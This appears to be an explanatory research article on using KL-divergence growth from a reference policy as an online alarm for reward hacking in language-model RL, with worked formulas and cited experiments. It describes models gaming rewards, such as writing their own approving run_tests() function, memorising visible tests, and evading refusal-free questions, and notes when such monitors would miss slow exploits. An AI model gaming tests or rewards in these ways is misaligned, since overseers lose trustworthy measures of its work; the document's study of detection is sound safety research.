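# KL divergence growth from the reference policy as an online alarm for reward hacking

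## What is KL divergence from a reference policy, and what would the alarm detect?

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The reference policy is a frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the one that training started from. Engineers track the KL divergence between the two during training to see how far the model has moved, and some read a sudden rise as a warning that the model has found a way to earn reward without doing its task.

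### Training by reward, and cheating on it

Reinforcement learning on a language model repeats a short cycle called a training step. The training program draws a batch of prompts, and the policy writes several responses, called rollouts, to each one. A scorer then gives each rollout a number, the reward. The scorer may be a model trained on human preferences, another language model acting as a judge, or a program that runs tests on code. Finally, an optimiser changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring rollouts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, and the next step starts from the changed policy. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) trained coding models with 16 prompts per step and, by default, 16 rollouts per prompt, so each update used 256 rollouts.

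Training optimises a proxy reward. The true reward is the quality the designers want, which they usually cannot compute. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward, or while lowering it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias term and noise. It defines hacking as a rise in the expected bias term during training while the expected true reward stays flat or falls.

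Deng and colleagues built a coding environment that shows how easily a model can get the reward for a correct solution without writing one. The prompt gives the model a programming problem and mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but it does not show that function. If the model writes its own run_tests(), the training environment runs the model's version. A rollout earns 0.5 points if the code compiles and 3 more if it passes either the real tests or the model's own. A wrong solution with a test function that approves anything therefore earns 3.5 points, the same as a correct solution. In a second environment, the prompt shows a few example tests, and policies learned to memorise them. One program for a grid-colouring problem returned stored answers for three particular grid sizes and 0 for every other grid.

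The hack rate, h, is the share of rollouts that use the exploit at a given step. Researchers define onset, the step at which hacking begins, in different ways. Deng and colleagues define it as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack.

### KL divergence in nats

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the definition is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence of the policy P from the reference policy Q is the average, weighted by P's probabilities, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between each outcome's probability under P and its probability under Q. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural.

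Suppose we sort all responses to one coding prompt by whether they contain a home-made run_tests(). The reference policy writes one 1% of the time, and the trained policy writes one 50% of the time. Responses with the function contribute 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.01) = 1.96 to the KL, and responses without it contribute 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.99) = −0.34, for a total of 1.61 nats. Grouping responses cannot raise the KL, so the KL over complete responses to this prompt is at least that large.

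KL divergence depends on the order of the distributions, and with the reference policy first, the same example gives 0.64 nats. For this reason, Lambert points out in *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on training models from human feedback, that "KL distance" is only a colloquial name. The order with the policy first, known as reverse KL, applies a large penalty where the policy puts substantial probability on text that is unlikely under the reference. KL divergence also doesn't measure quality. If the behaviour that went from 1% to 50% had been a correct algorithm that the reference policy rarely found, the result would still be 1.61 nats.

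### From tokens to whole responses

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, and the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Logarithms turn products into sums. The log-ratio for a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a sum over its tokens:

ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = Σ_t ln( π(y_t | x, earlier tokens) / π_ref(y_t | x, earlier tokens) )

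Here π is the policy and π_ref the reference policy. The KL of the whole response is the average of this sum over responses the policy writes. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) proves the equivalent statement that the response's KL is the sum, over positions, of the expected KL at each position. This leads directly to the recipe in Lambert's chapter, which is to sample a response from the policy, add up its tokens' log-probabilities under each model, and subtract the reference total from the policy total. Engineers also use other estimators of the same quantity, some of them less noisy.

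Dividing the per-response KL by the number of tokens in the response gives the per-token KL, a relation that *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses explicitly. *GrowMTP* (2026) reports a per-token KL to a fixed reference that stays below 0.007 nats throughout training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practical manual, gives 3 to 10 nats per response as the healthy range. These figures can be consistent, since 0.007 nats per token comes to 7 nats in a response of 1,000 tokens. Per-response KL can also change with length alone. At a constant 0.004 nats per token, it doubles from 2 to 4 nats when a policy's responses grow from 500 to 1,000 tokens.

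### Four quantities with similar names

Write D_t for the KL of the policy from the reference policy after training step t, in nats per response. Four different things then go by names like "KL" or "per-step KL":

- Cumulative KL is D_t itself, the total divergence from the reference policy.
- The KL growth rate is the change in that total over one step, g_t = D_t − D_(t−1).
- KL acceleration is the change in the growth rate over one step, g_t − g_(t−1).
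- Update KL is the divergence between the policy just before an update and the policy just after it. The reference policy plays no part in it.

Despite its name, cumulative KL is not the sum of the update KLs. Suppose the reference policy answers "yes" half the time and the trained policy moves in one step from 70% "yes" to 30% "yes". Cumulative KL is 0.08 nats both before and after the step, so its growth rate is zero, yet the update KL is 0.34 nats. Update KL can also be small while cumulative KL grows quickly. On the earlier coding prompt, the reference policy writes its own tests 1% of the time. If the trained policy goes from doing so 50% of the time to 55% in one step, the update KL is only 0.005 nats, while cumulative KL rises by 0.23 nats, nearly fifty times as much. Update KL could therefore stay low while an exploit spreads.

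Dashboards and papers differ in which of these quantities they report, and some report more than one. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation, which covers a widely used implementation of the PPO training algorithm, lists `objective/kl` for the divergence from the reference policy and `policy/approxkl_avg` for the divergence between consecutive policies, and warns that they are not the same. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) combines a penalty on divergence from the reference policy with a separate limit on divergence from the previous policy. (GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, scores each rollout against others for the same prompt.) *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026), which concerns simulated control tasks, charts update KL per training iteration and defines a "spike" as an update above 0.04. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) adds "replay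 KL", computed at each step between the current policy and whichever earlier policy produced the stored samples. A reader who sees "KL per step" should therefore check which two policies are being compared and whether the plot shows a level or a change.

Cumulative KL and its growth rate can also point in opposite directions. The numbers below are invented.

| Run | D at step 100 | D at step 101 | D at step 102 | Growth rate at step 102 | Acceleration at step 102 |
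|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.00 | 9.02 | 9.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| C | 4.00 | 4.35 | 4.70 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

Run A's KL divergence from its reference policy is large but has nearly stopped growing. Run B's is still small, but its growth rate has just jumped. Run C's is growing as fast as run B's at step 102, but it was already growing at that rate.

### The claim behind the alarm

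Some practitioners already treat a sudden jump in KL, like run B's, as a sign of cheating. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats a slow rise in KL as fine and a sudden spike as a problem, with reward hacking among the possible causes. *KL divergence explosion*, a documentation page for an automatic training monitor, describes runaway KL as "usually the prelude to reward hacking". In *What Broke & Why*, a book about failures in his or her own training runs, Verma (2026) writes that a sudden spike in KL to the reference policy is often a sign of reward hacking or instability, and that dashboard panels give 30 to 100 steps of warning.

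The claim is that the KL growth rate stays within a usual range while a policy learns its task normally, and jumps well above that range at or before the onset of reward hacking. Because the claim concerns the growth rate, it can hold at any level of cumulative KL. Much of the published advice refers only to KL "spiking", which could mean either a high level or a fast rise.

Such a signal is appealing because nobody needs to know the exploit in advance. The calculation uses only the probabilities that two models assign to text the policy has already written. Engineers also can't schedule an inspection for the step where hacking begins, because that step varies too much between runs. Deng and colleagues trained each of eight recipes ten times with different random seeds, and used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The predictions were off by 23.5% on average.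 Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in an automated judge and found that hacking began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. In two of their eight settings, the policy never hacked.

The alarm is useful only if the jump in KL growth occurs. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that a policy can exploit something as small as a sycophantic tone while barely changing total KL. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) goes further, arguing that the reward and KL curves together give no signal of reward hacking, since KL stays within its configured bound while quality falls. That argument is about the level of KL, and KL can start growing much faster while still within its bound. The survey's point is harder to answer, because an exploit that barely changes the probabilities of the text will barely change the growth rate either.

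The jump must also come early enough to act on. If onset is the point at which half of all rollouts contain the exploit, an alarm that fires at onset comes when 128 of the 256 responses in a batch already contain it. Wang, Hao and colleagues instead define onset as the first step at which the gap between proxy and clean reward and the share of high-scoring responses with the shortcut both pass set thresholds. In nearly every run, the shortcut's rate rose by at least 40% over the 100 steps after that point. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds, and for one planted bias the resulting onsets ran from step 301 to step 443. That range is wider than a lead of 30 to 100 steps, so the same alarm could count as early under one pair of thresholds and late under another.

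Last, ordinary learning and ordinary accidents must seldom make KL jump, which may be the most demanding requirement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists three causes of exploding KL besides hacking: a learning rate that is too high, collapse onto a single response template, and one unlucky batch. Verma reports KL spikes in entropy collapse, where the policy's responses to a prompt become identical, typically between steps 20 and 50. Verma also reports rising KL between steps 50 and 150 in one common form of reward hacking, where the policy fills its responses with rewarded but degenerate text. KL can rise in healthy runs too. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, shows a run of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, trained with no KL penalty, in which the reward climbs while KL to the reference policy rises and then wanders. Lambert calls this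 a healthy shape, so an alarm would have to stay silent throughout such a run.

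## Why not simply set a limit on total KL?

A simpler alternative to an alarm on KL growth is to stop or inspect the run when cumulative KL passes a fixed number of nats. Training software already logs cumulative KL, and a limit needs no baseline. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* in effect sets such a limit when it calls 3 to 10 nats per response healthy. A fixed limit would work if true reward began to fall at about the same KL in every run.

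### How true reward changes with KL

Most later work on this question builds on an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Finding the point where true reward starts to fall requires measuring it throughout training, and paying people to rate that many responses costs too much. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 comparisons by scoring pairs of responses with the gold model and marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They kept a tenth for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised policies against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

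They optimised with reinforcement learning (PPO), in most runs without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This changes no weights, but it still shifts the distribution of responses away from the reference policy by ln n − (n−1)/n nats, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

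With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. One prompt in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses by proxy score is "A sponge", which scores 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 describes a tornado, and scores 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. But single prompts are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. At n = 30,000, the best response by proxy score is a definition of a pothole, which has a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

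Gao and colleagues fitted those averages with formulas in d, the square root of cumulative KL:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gold score relative to the starting policy. The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method. This β is not the KL coefficient, which engineers also write as β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the scores up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails near the start of training. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to responses drifting away from the kind of text the proxy was trained on.

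### Where the peak lies

The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For reinforcement learning,

dR/dd = α − β ln d − β = 0, so d* = exp(α/β − 1).

The KL at the peak is d* squared, and the gold score there is β·d*. For best-of-n, the same step gives d* = α/(2β) and a peak score of α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

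Gao and colleagues plot their fitted constants but don't list them, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose α = 0.5 and β = 0.2. Then d* = exp(1.5) = 4.48, which corresponds to 20 nats, and the gold score peaks at 0.90. For reinforcement learning, they found that one value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell as the proxies grew. If a larger proxy lowers β to 0.16, the peak moves to d* = 8.37, or 70 nats, with a gold score of 1.34. The 20% drop in β multiplies the KL at the peak by 3.5 because d* depends exponentially on α/β.

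Setting the limit too low or too high reduces the final gold score. A 20-nat limit would stop the run with the larger proxy at a gold score of 1.17, 13% below its peak. A 70-nat limit would let the gold score of the run with the smaller proxy fall to 0.63, 30% below its peak.

### Why one limit does not fit every run

Some of Gao and colleagues' findings do favour a limit. For a fixed method, the curves changed smoothly with proxy size, so measurements on a few proxies can predict the curve for another. Policy size also hardly mattered, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL.

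Fitting α and β requires measurements of true reward. An engineer who has these for the current run can monitor true reward directly. Without them, the engineer must use a limit from another run, which may differ in how much data the proxy was trained on, the optimisation method, or how often the proxy was retrained.

The peak in true reward shifts with the amount of data used to train the proxy, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the shift. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They prove, for a simplified model, that the achievable gain in true reward grows as the square root of the smaller of K and log M, where K is the KL budget and M is the number of comparisons that trained the proxy. The budget should then grow in step with log M, so ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats. They trained proxies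 on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and the peak gold score followed the predicted curve closely. However, they optimised only with best-of-n and by reweighting the reference policy's own responses, and left training a policy for future work.

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same optimisation. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, while each reinforcement learning step starts where the previous one ended. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. They add that some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward, while small, well-aimed changes can greatly alter its behaviour.

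*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du et al., 2026) reports much larger KL for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n sampling. Best-of-256 reached at most about 4.5 nats. Reinforcement learning, even with a KL penalty, passed 4 nats before the first scheduled evaluation of a pilot run. After 600 steps, the KL was 112 and 119 nats for policies built on Qwen models, and 179 and 261 nats for policies built on Llama models. In one of the Qwen runs, the gold score kept improving until step 370, and a 10-nat limit would very probably have stopped that run long before then.

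Retraining the proxy moves the peak again. If engineers split a run into k equal stretches and train a fresh proxy before each, Gao and colleagues calculate that the curve becomes d(α − β ln d + β ln k), assuming α and β stay constant and the distances add up. Its peak is at k·exp(α/β − 1), so the KL at the peak grows with k squared, and four rounds would raise it sixteenfold. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports an experiment with four such rounds and a small policy of about 410 million parameters. The fall in gold score shrank from round to round as the proxies improved, which is consistent with the predicted direction. Gains faded after three rounds, and a small fall remained after the fourth.

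A very high limit is still useful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert's textbook, explains that researchers watch KL partly because a very large value can point to a bug or a broken model.

### The same curves in later experiments

Direct alignment algorithms skip the reward model and train the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether these methods decline in the same way. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three algorithms (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven KL coefficients. Instead of a gold score, they used the rate at which GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

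Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with looser KL constraints usually did best after a quarter of one pass through the training data, then got worse while KL kept rising. Under the same settings, the smallest model reached much higher KL and its win rate fell almost at once, while the win rate of the largest model trained with IPO barely fell. Model size mattered here, unlike for Gao and colleagues' two policies.

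The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support the conclusion that win rates rise and then fall more firmly than they support any particular formula, and an engineer should be wary of extrapolating a peak from a few early points.

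In newer experiments, the fall in true reward sometimes disappears. Wang, Du and colleagues used two gold reward models with 8 billion parameters each and found that gold scores levelled off instead of collapsing, which they attribute to the KL penalty. Reward hacking continued, and by step 600 the gold scores did not match 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward. Llama policies trained against one proxy left 98% of neutral factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. When true reward levels off, it has no clear peak at which to set a KL limit.

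The same study also compared different combinations of policy and proxy at 4 nats of KL. The unmatched share ranged from −14%, where the gold score gained more than the proxy score, to 45%. An alarm based only on the KL level would treat these runs alike.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with an online form of DPO, in which a judge model compares fresh responses throughout training. Gold ratings fell in some runs, with one policy dropping from a peak of 803 Elo points (a scale based on pairwise wins) to 501 by step 460. When they varied the KL coefficient, using a different kind of judge, looser constraints mostly gave better results. Lowering the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122, while the logged KL rose from 0.06 to 0.89. They caution that these KL values come from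 smoothed logs and don't establish a safe divergence threshold. The ratings also need some caution because the gold evaluator is another language model. In another run, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated checkpoint shared the same opening line.

A limit on total KL can also fail at any value above zero. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a tiny model with a handful of possible outputs and two faulty proxies. One proxy overrates rare, poor outputs, and optimising it raises true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67 before it falls again. The other overrates an output that is already common, and optimising it lowers true reward from the start, so the only safe KL limit for that proxy is zero.

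### Distance from a trusted policy as a detector

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested distance directly as a detector of reward hacking in simulations of road traffic and epidemic policy. They found that larger policy networks often earned more proxy reward and less true reward, sometimes after an abrupt change in behaviour. In one traffic simulation, the proxy reward was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept the other cars moving quickly and left its passengers stuck.

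The Polynomaly benchmark tests whether a program can catch such policies without seeing true reward. For each of five tasks, one author labelled 10 to 23 policies of different sizes as acceptable or problematic according to their true reward, and unclear cases were dropped. The detector gets one trusted policy with acceptable reward. It runs the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compares the probabilities that the two policies assign to possible actions in the same situation.

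The detector uses two distances. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average KL of the two distributions from their midpoint, and the Hellinger distance compares the square roots of their probabilities. Unlike KL, both are symmetric and have a maximum value. The detector takes either the mean or the range of these distances over a rollout as its anomaly score. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing gives 50%.

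| Task and flaw in the proxy reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merge, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
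| Epidemic policy, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The samples are also small. The epidemic task has only 42 pairs of problematic and acceptable policies, so 45.2% is 19 correctly ordered pairs and 88.1% is 37.

Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F-1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of problematic policies it catches. The best score is the highest over all possible thresholds, with the labels already known. Even so, all three detectors scored 0.824 on the first task in the table, the same as flagging all ten policies. Distance carried some information about hacking, but no single distance and threshold worked across tasks.

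On two tasks, the range of the distances did much better than their mean, which hints that variation in distance can contain information the mean does not. But that range is taken over moments within one rollout, while a KL growth alarm would measure change across training steps.

A later detector, from *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), also measures distance, but in the internal representation of a specially trained reward model. It calculates how far each response lies from the starting model's responses, and its signal is the share of responses that are statistical outliers, for instance at the 1% level. In the paper's experiments, that share tracked the emergence of the outliers that the paper associates with hacking. Unlike KL, the method needs that particular kind of reward model.

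### What a growth signal would have to add

A growth alarm can compare a run with its own recent past, so it doesn't need a number from another run as a limit does. It may still share a limit's other weaknesses. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, cumulative KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. If cumulative KL at step t is D = c·t², its growth rate is about 2ct, which climbs steadily whether or not the policy is hacking.

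If the invented run whose true reward peaks at 20 nats reaches that peak at step 100, c is 0.002. KL then grows by 0.2 nats per step at step 50, 0.4 at step 100 and 0.8 at step 200, with a constant acceleration of 0.004. True reward starts falling at step 100, but nothing in the KL series marks the change.

On such a path, a fixed limit on the growth rate is equivalent to a limit on total KL. The growth rate equals 2√(cD), so an alarm set at 0.4 nats per step fires when cumulative KL reaches 20 nats, just as a 20-nat limit would. A growth alarm adds information only if it compares growth with the rate predicted by the run's own smooth path, and if the start of hacking pushes KL off that path by more than the usual noise between steps. Slow overoptimisation of the kind Gao and colleagues measured gives little reason to expect such a deviation. Sudden changes in behaviour like those in Pan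 and colleagues' simulations are better candidates, although most of those appeared between policies of different sizes rather than between steps of a single run.

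## Why would KL growth change when a policy starts to exploit its reward?

Simple models of training that can be solved by hand show why KL grows smoothly during a run and how an exploit could change that growth.

### Why KL accelerates in ordinary training

If a reference policy answers "yes" to some question half the time and training raises that rate to 55%, the KL divergence is 0.0050 nats. At 60% it is 0.0201 nats, and at 65% it is 0.0457. Doubling the change in the rate multiplies the KL by about four, and tripling it multiplies the KL by about nine.

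KL behaves this way because it is zero when the two policies match and positive whenever they differ. Matching policies sit at the bottom of a curve, where the slope is zero, so the first term that matters for a small change is the squared one:

D ≈ ½ · δᵀFδ

Here δ is the list of changes to the policy's weights, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small weight changes alter the policy's probabilities. If every step moves the weights by the same amount in the same direction, δ grows in proportion to the step number t, and D = c·t² for some constant c. The rate of KL growth then increases linearly with t, so positive acceleration is normal in steady learning.

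This accounts for the quadratic growth that Gao and colleagues measured in runs without a KL penalty. It also suggests that the updates in those runs pointed in a consistent direction. If they had pointed in unrelated directions, the squared distance would have grown by about the same amount at each step, and D would have risen linearly.

A change in KL growth is easier to spot in √D than in D, because √D = √c·t grows linearly with t. In the invented run with c = 0.002, √D rises by 0.045 at every step. An exploit that speeds up KL growth would bend this line, but so would a change in the learning rate, since doubling the size of every update doubles the slope.

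In 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* reported that the preference model's score (the proxy reward) rose roughly in proportion to √D, the square root of the KL divergence, during training. This held for policies of up to 52 billion parameters, although some of the smaller ones became unstable. Its explanation is that the starting policy was never optimised for this reward, so a small policy change of size δ alters the reward in proportion to δ but KL in proportion to δ². It also suggests that such predictable curves might help detect unexpected behaviour emerging during training, which is close to the idea behind the alarm. Gao and colleagues later found that proxy scores eventually became roughly linear in √D too, though a straight line through the origin fitted their best-of-n scores poorly.

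### How reward reshapes the reference policy

The quadratic rule describes small changes. For larger ones, F changes as the policy moves, and we can work out how from a model of reward's effect on the policy.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe the policy that makes the best trade between expected reward and a KL penalty with coefficient β. It is

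π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(λ·r(y)) / Z(λ), with λ = 1/β.

An exponential tilt of the reference policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward r. λ sets the strength of the tilt, and Z(λ) rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Training without a penalty can follow the same family of policies. Natural policy gradient corrects each policy-gradient update using the inverse of F. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that, when a policy has a separate parameter for every possible action, each update multiplies each action's probability by an exponential factor. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the rule as π_new = π_old · exp(ηQ)/z, where η is the step size, Q is the expected reward that follows an action, and z rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If we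 treat a whole response as one action with a fixed reward, Q is simply r. After t updates, the factors multiply to a tilt with λ = ηt, so λ grows in proportion to the number of training steps.

The KL of a tilted policy follows in a few lines. Let ψ(λ) = ln Z(λ).

1. Differentiating once gives the mean reward under the tilted policy, ψ′ = E[r]. Differentiating again gives the variance, ψ″ = Var(r).
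2. The log-ratio of the two policies is λr − ψ. Averaging it over the tilted policy gives D = λψ′ − ψ.
3. Differentiating D gives dD/dλ = ψ′ + λψ″ − ψ′ = λ·Var(r).
4. Mean reward changes at the rate dE[r]/dλ = Var(r), so dividing one rate by the other gives dD/dE[r] = λ.

*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026), which concerns the fine-tuning of robot-control policies, proves the first three lines, and the fourth follows from them.

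If λ rises by η at each step, the KL growth rate is g = η·λ·Var(r). While the variance of the reward stays constant, the KL divergence D again follows the quadratic path ½λ²·Var(r). If the variance jumps, the growth rate jumps too.

The variance of the reward is small when nearly all rollouts earn the same score, and largest when they are split evenly between high and low scores. In Deng and colleagues' coding environment, a program that compiles earns 3.5 points if it passes and 0.5 if it fails. If 1% of rollouts pass, the variance is 0.09. If half pass, it is 2.25, 25 times as large. So when an exploit spreads from 1% of rollouts to half of them, each further small increase in tilt adds much more KL.

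The fourth line implies that KL growth equals λ times the growth in mean proxy reward, so the two rise together. In this model, an engineer who watches the proxy reward sees the exploit spread at about the same time, and KL growth adds no information. It can add information only if real training departs from the tilt.

### One exploit, from rare to dominant

Now sort all responses into those that use a particular exploit and those that don't. The reference policy uses it at a base rate ε, and the trained policy at hack rate h. If training changes nothing else, the KL is

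D = h·ln(h/ε) + (1−h)·ln((1−h)/(1−ε)).

Its slope is dD/dh = logit h − logit ε, where logit p = ln(p/(1−p)) is the log-odds of p. Under the tilt, each step multiplies the odds of hacking by the same factor, so logit h rises by a constant amount s per step. This adoption speed s is the step size η times the extra reward that the exploit earns. A straight line in log-odds is an S-shaped logistic curve in h, with slope dh/dt = s·h(1−h). Multiplying the two slopes gives the KL growth rate:

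g = s·h(1−h)·(logit h − logit ε)

This is the earlier formula η·λ·Var(r) applied to two reward levels. The factor h(1−h) comes from the variance, and the difference in log-odds comes from λ.

Suppose the reference policy uses the exploit once in a thousand responses, and the log-odds of using it rise by 0.1 per step. The table shows the run from step 0, when the hack rate equals the base rate.

| Hack rate | Step | KL (nats) | KL growth rate (nats per step) | KL acceleration |
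|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23 | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| 10% | 47 | 0.37 | 0.042 | 0.0043 |
| 26% | 59 | 1.22 | 0.113 | 0.0073 |
| 50% | 69 | 2.76 | 0.173 | 0.0025 |
| 57% | 72 | 3.25 | 0.176 | 0.0000 |
| 90% | 91 | 5.89 | 0.082 | −0.0057 |
| 99% | 115 | 6.78 | 0.011 | −0.0010 |

At a hack rate of 1%, a batch of 256 rollouts contains two or three hacks, but KL has risen by only 0.014 nats and is growing at about 1/77 of its peak rate. Growth peaks at a hack rate of 57%, where (2h−1)(logit h − logit ε) = 1. The peak comes slightly after the halfway point because λ is still rising when the variance starts to fall. KL growth accelerates fastest earlier, at a hack rate of 26%. At full adoption, KL reaches ln(1/ε), or 6.9 nats.

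A surge in KL growth thus marks the exploit's takeover and comes well after the first hack. Deng and colleagues define onset as the step at which half of the rollouts hack, which is step 69 here. KL growth rises fastest 10 steps before onset and peaks 3 steps after it. The 30 to 100 steps of warning that Verma attributes to dashboard panels would be hard to get in this run. Thirty steps before onset, the hack rate is 4.7% and KL is growing by 0.018 nats per step, a tenth of the peak rate. A warning 100 steps ahead is impossible because onset comes only 69 steps into the run.

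When a policy adopts the hack more slowly, there is more time to detect it, but the signal is weaker because KL growth scales with s and its acceleration with s². At s = 0.02, the hack rate takes 52 steps instead of 10 to go from 26% to 50%, but KL growth peaks at 0.035 nats per step and its acceleration at 0.0003.

KL growth also depends on the exploit's base rate, which is how often the reference policy already uses it. An exploit with a base rate of 10% adds at most 2.3 nats, and at s = 0.1 its growth peaks at 0.064 nats per step. One with a base rate of one in a million adds up to 13.8 nats and peaks at 0.35 nats per step. Common exploits therefore give a weaker signal, and they also leave the engineer less time to respond because they take over sooner. At a 10% base rate, half of all rollouts use the exploit by step 22.

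*Countdown-Code* (2026) measured a fairly common exploit by training models on a number puzzle with a loophole and then testing them on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The hack rate of one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, rose from 4% before any fine-tuning to 41% after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By the one-exploit formula, that rise takes 0.67 nats, while reaching 41% from a base rate of one in a thousand would take 2.2 nats.

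### The same exploit in a run that is already moving

A real policy also learns other things while it learns to hack. KL over complete responses equals the KL of the split between hacks and non-hacks, plus the average KL within the two groups. If ordinary learning changes both groups equally, its KL adds to the KL from the exploit.

The same exploit is harder to detect when it takes over later in a run. Suppose ordinary learning follows the invented path D = 0.002·t². If the exploit from the table reaches its peak growth at step 100, it raises KL growth from 0.40 to 0.58 nats per step, an increase of 44%, and the slope of √D from 0.045 to 0.060. If it peaks at step 300, ordinary learning is already adding 1.20 nats per step, so the exploit raises KL growth by only 15% and the slope of √D to just 0.051.

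Acceleration doesn't fade in this way. Ordinary learning contributes 0.004 throughout, and the exploit raises the total to a peak of 0.011 whether it starts early or late. However, acceleration is a difference of differences, so noise in the measured KL affects it much more.

### Where training departs from the smooth curve

The logistic curve assumes that every response contributes to training in proportion to its probability. With a base rate of one hack per thousand responses, a batch of 256 rollouts contains at least one hack only 23% of the time, so when the takeover starts depends on chance. It cannot start if the policy never produces the exploit. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a two-outcome model, where a behaviour with zero probability stays at zero.

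The adoption speed, s, also varies. In the model, a higher base rate means an earlier onset if s is the same. But Deng and colleagues found that a policy that hacked more before training could take substantially longer to reach onset than one that hacked less. Even with the same starting policy, changing the prompt order, the number of rollouts per prompt or the learning rate shifted the onset, and more rollouts per prompt made it earlier.

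Results from their simulator do support using log-odds. The simulator tracks the probability of a correct answer, a hack or anything else on each prompt, and updates the log-odds according to the outcomes sampled at each step. Outcomes on one prompt can affect the others. After fitting the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they used it to predict the median onset of hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes. The error was 11.3%, less than half the error from using five actual runs of each recipe.

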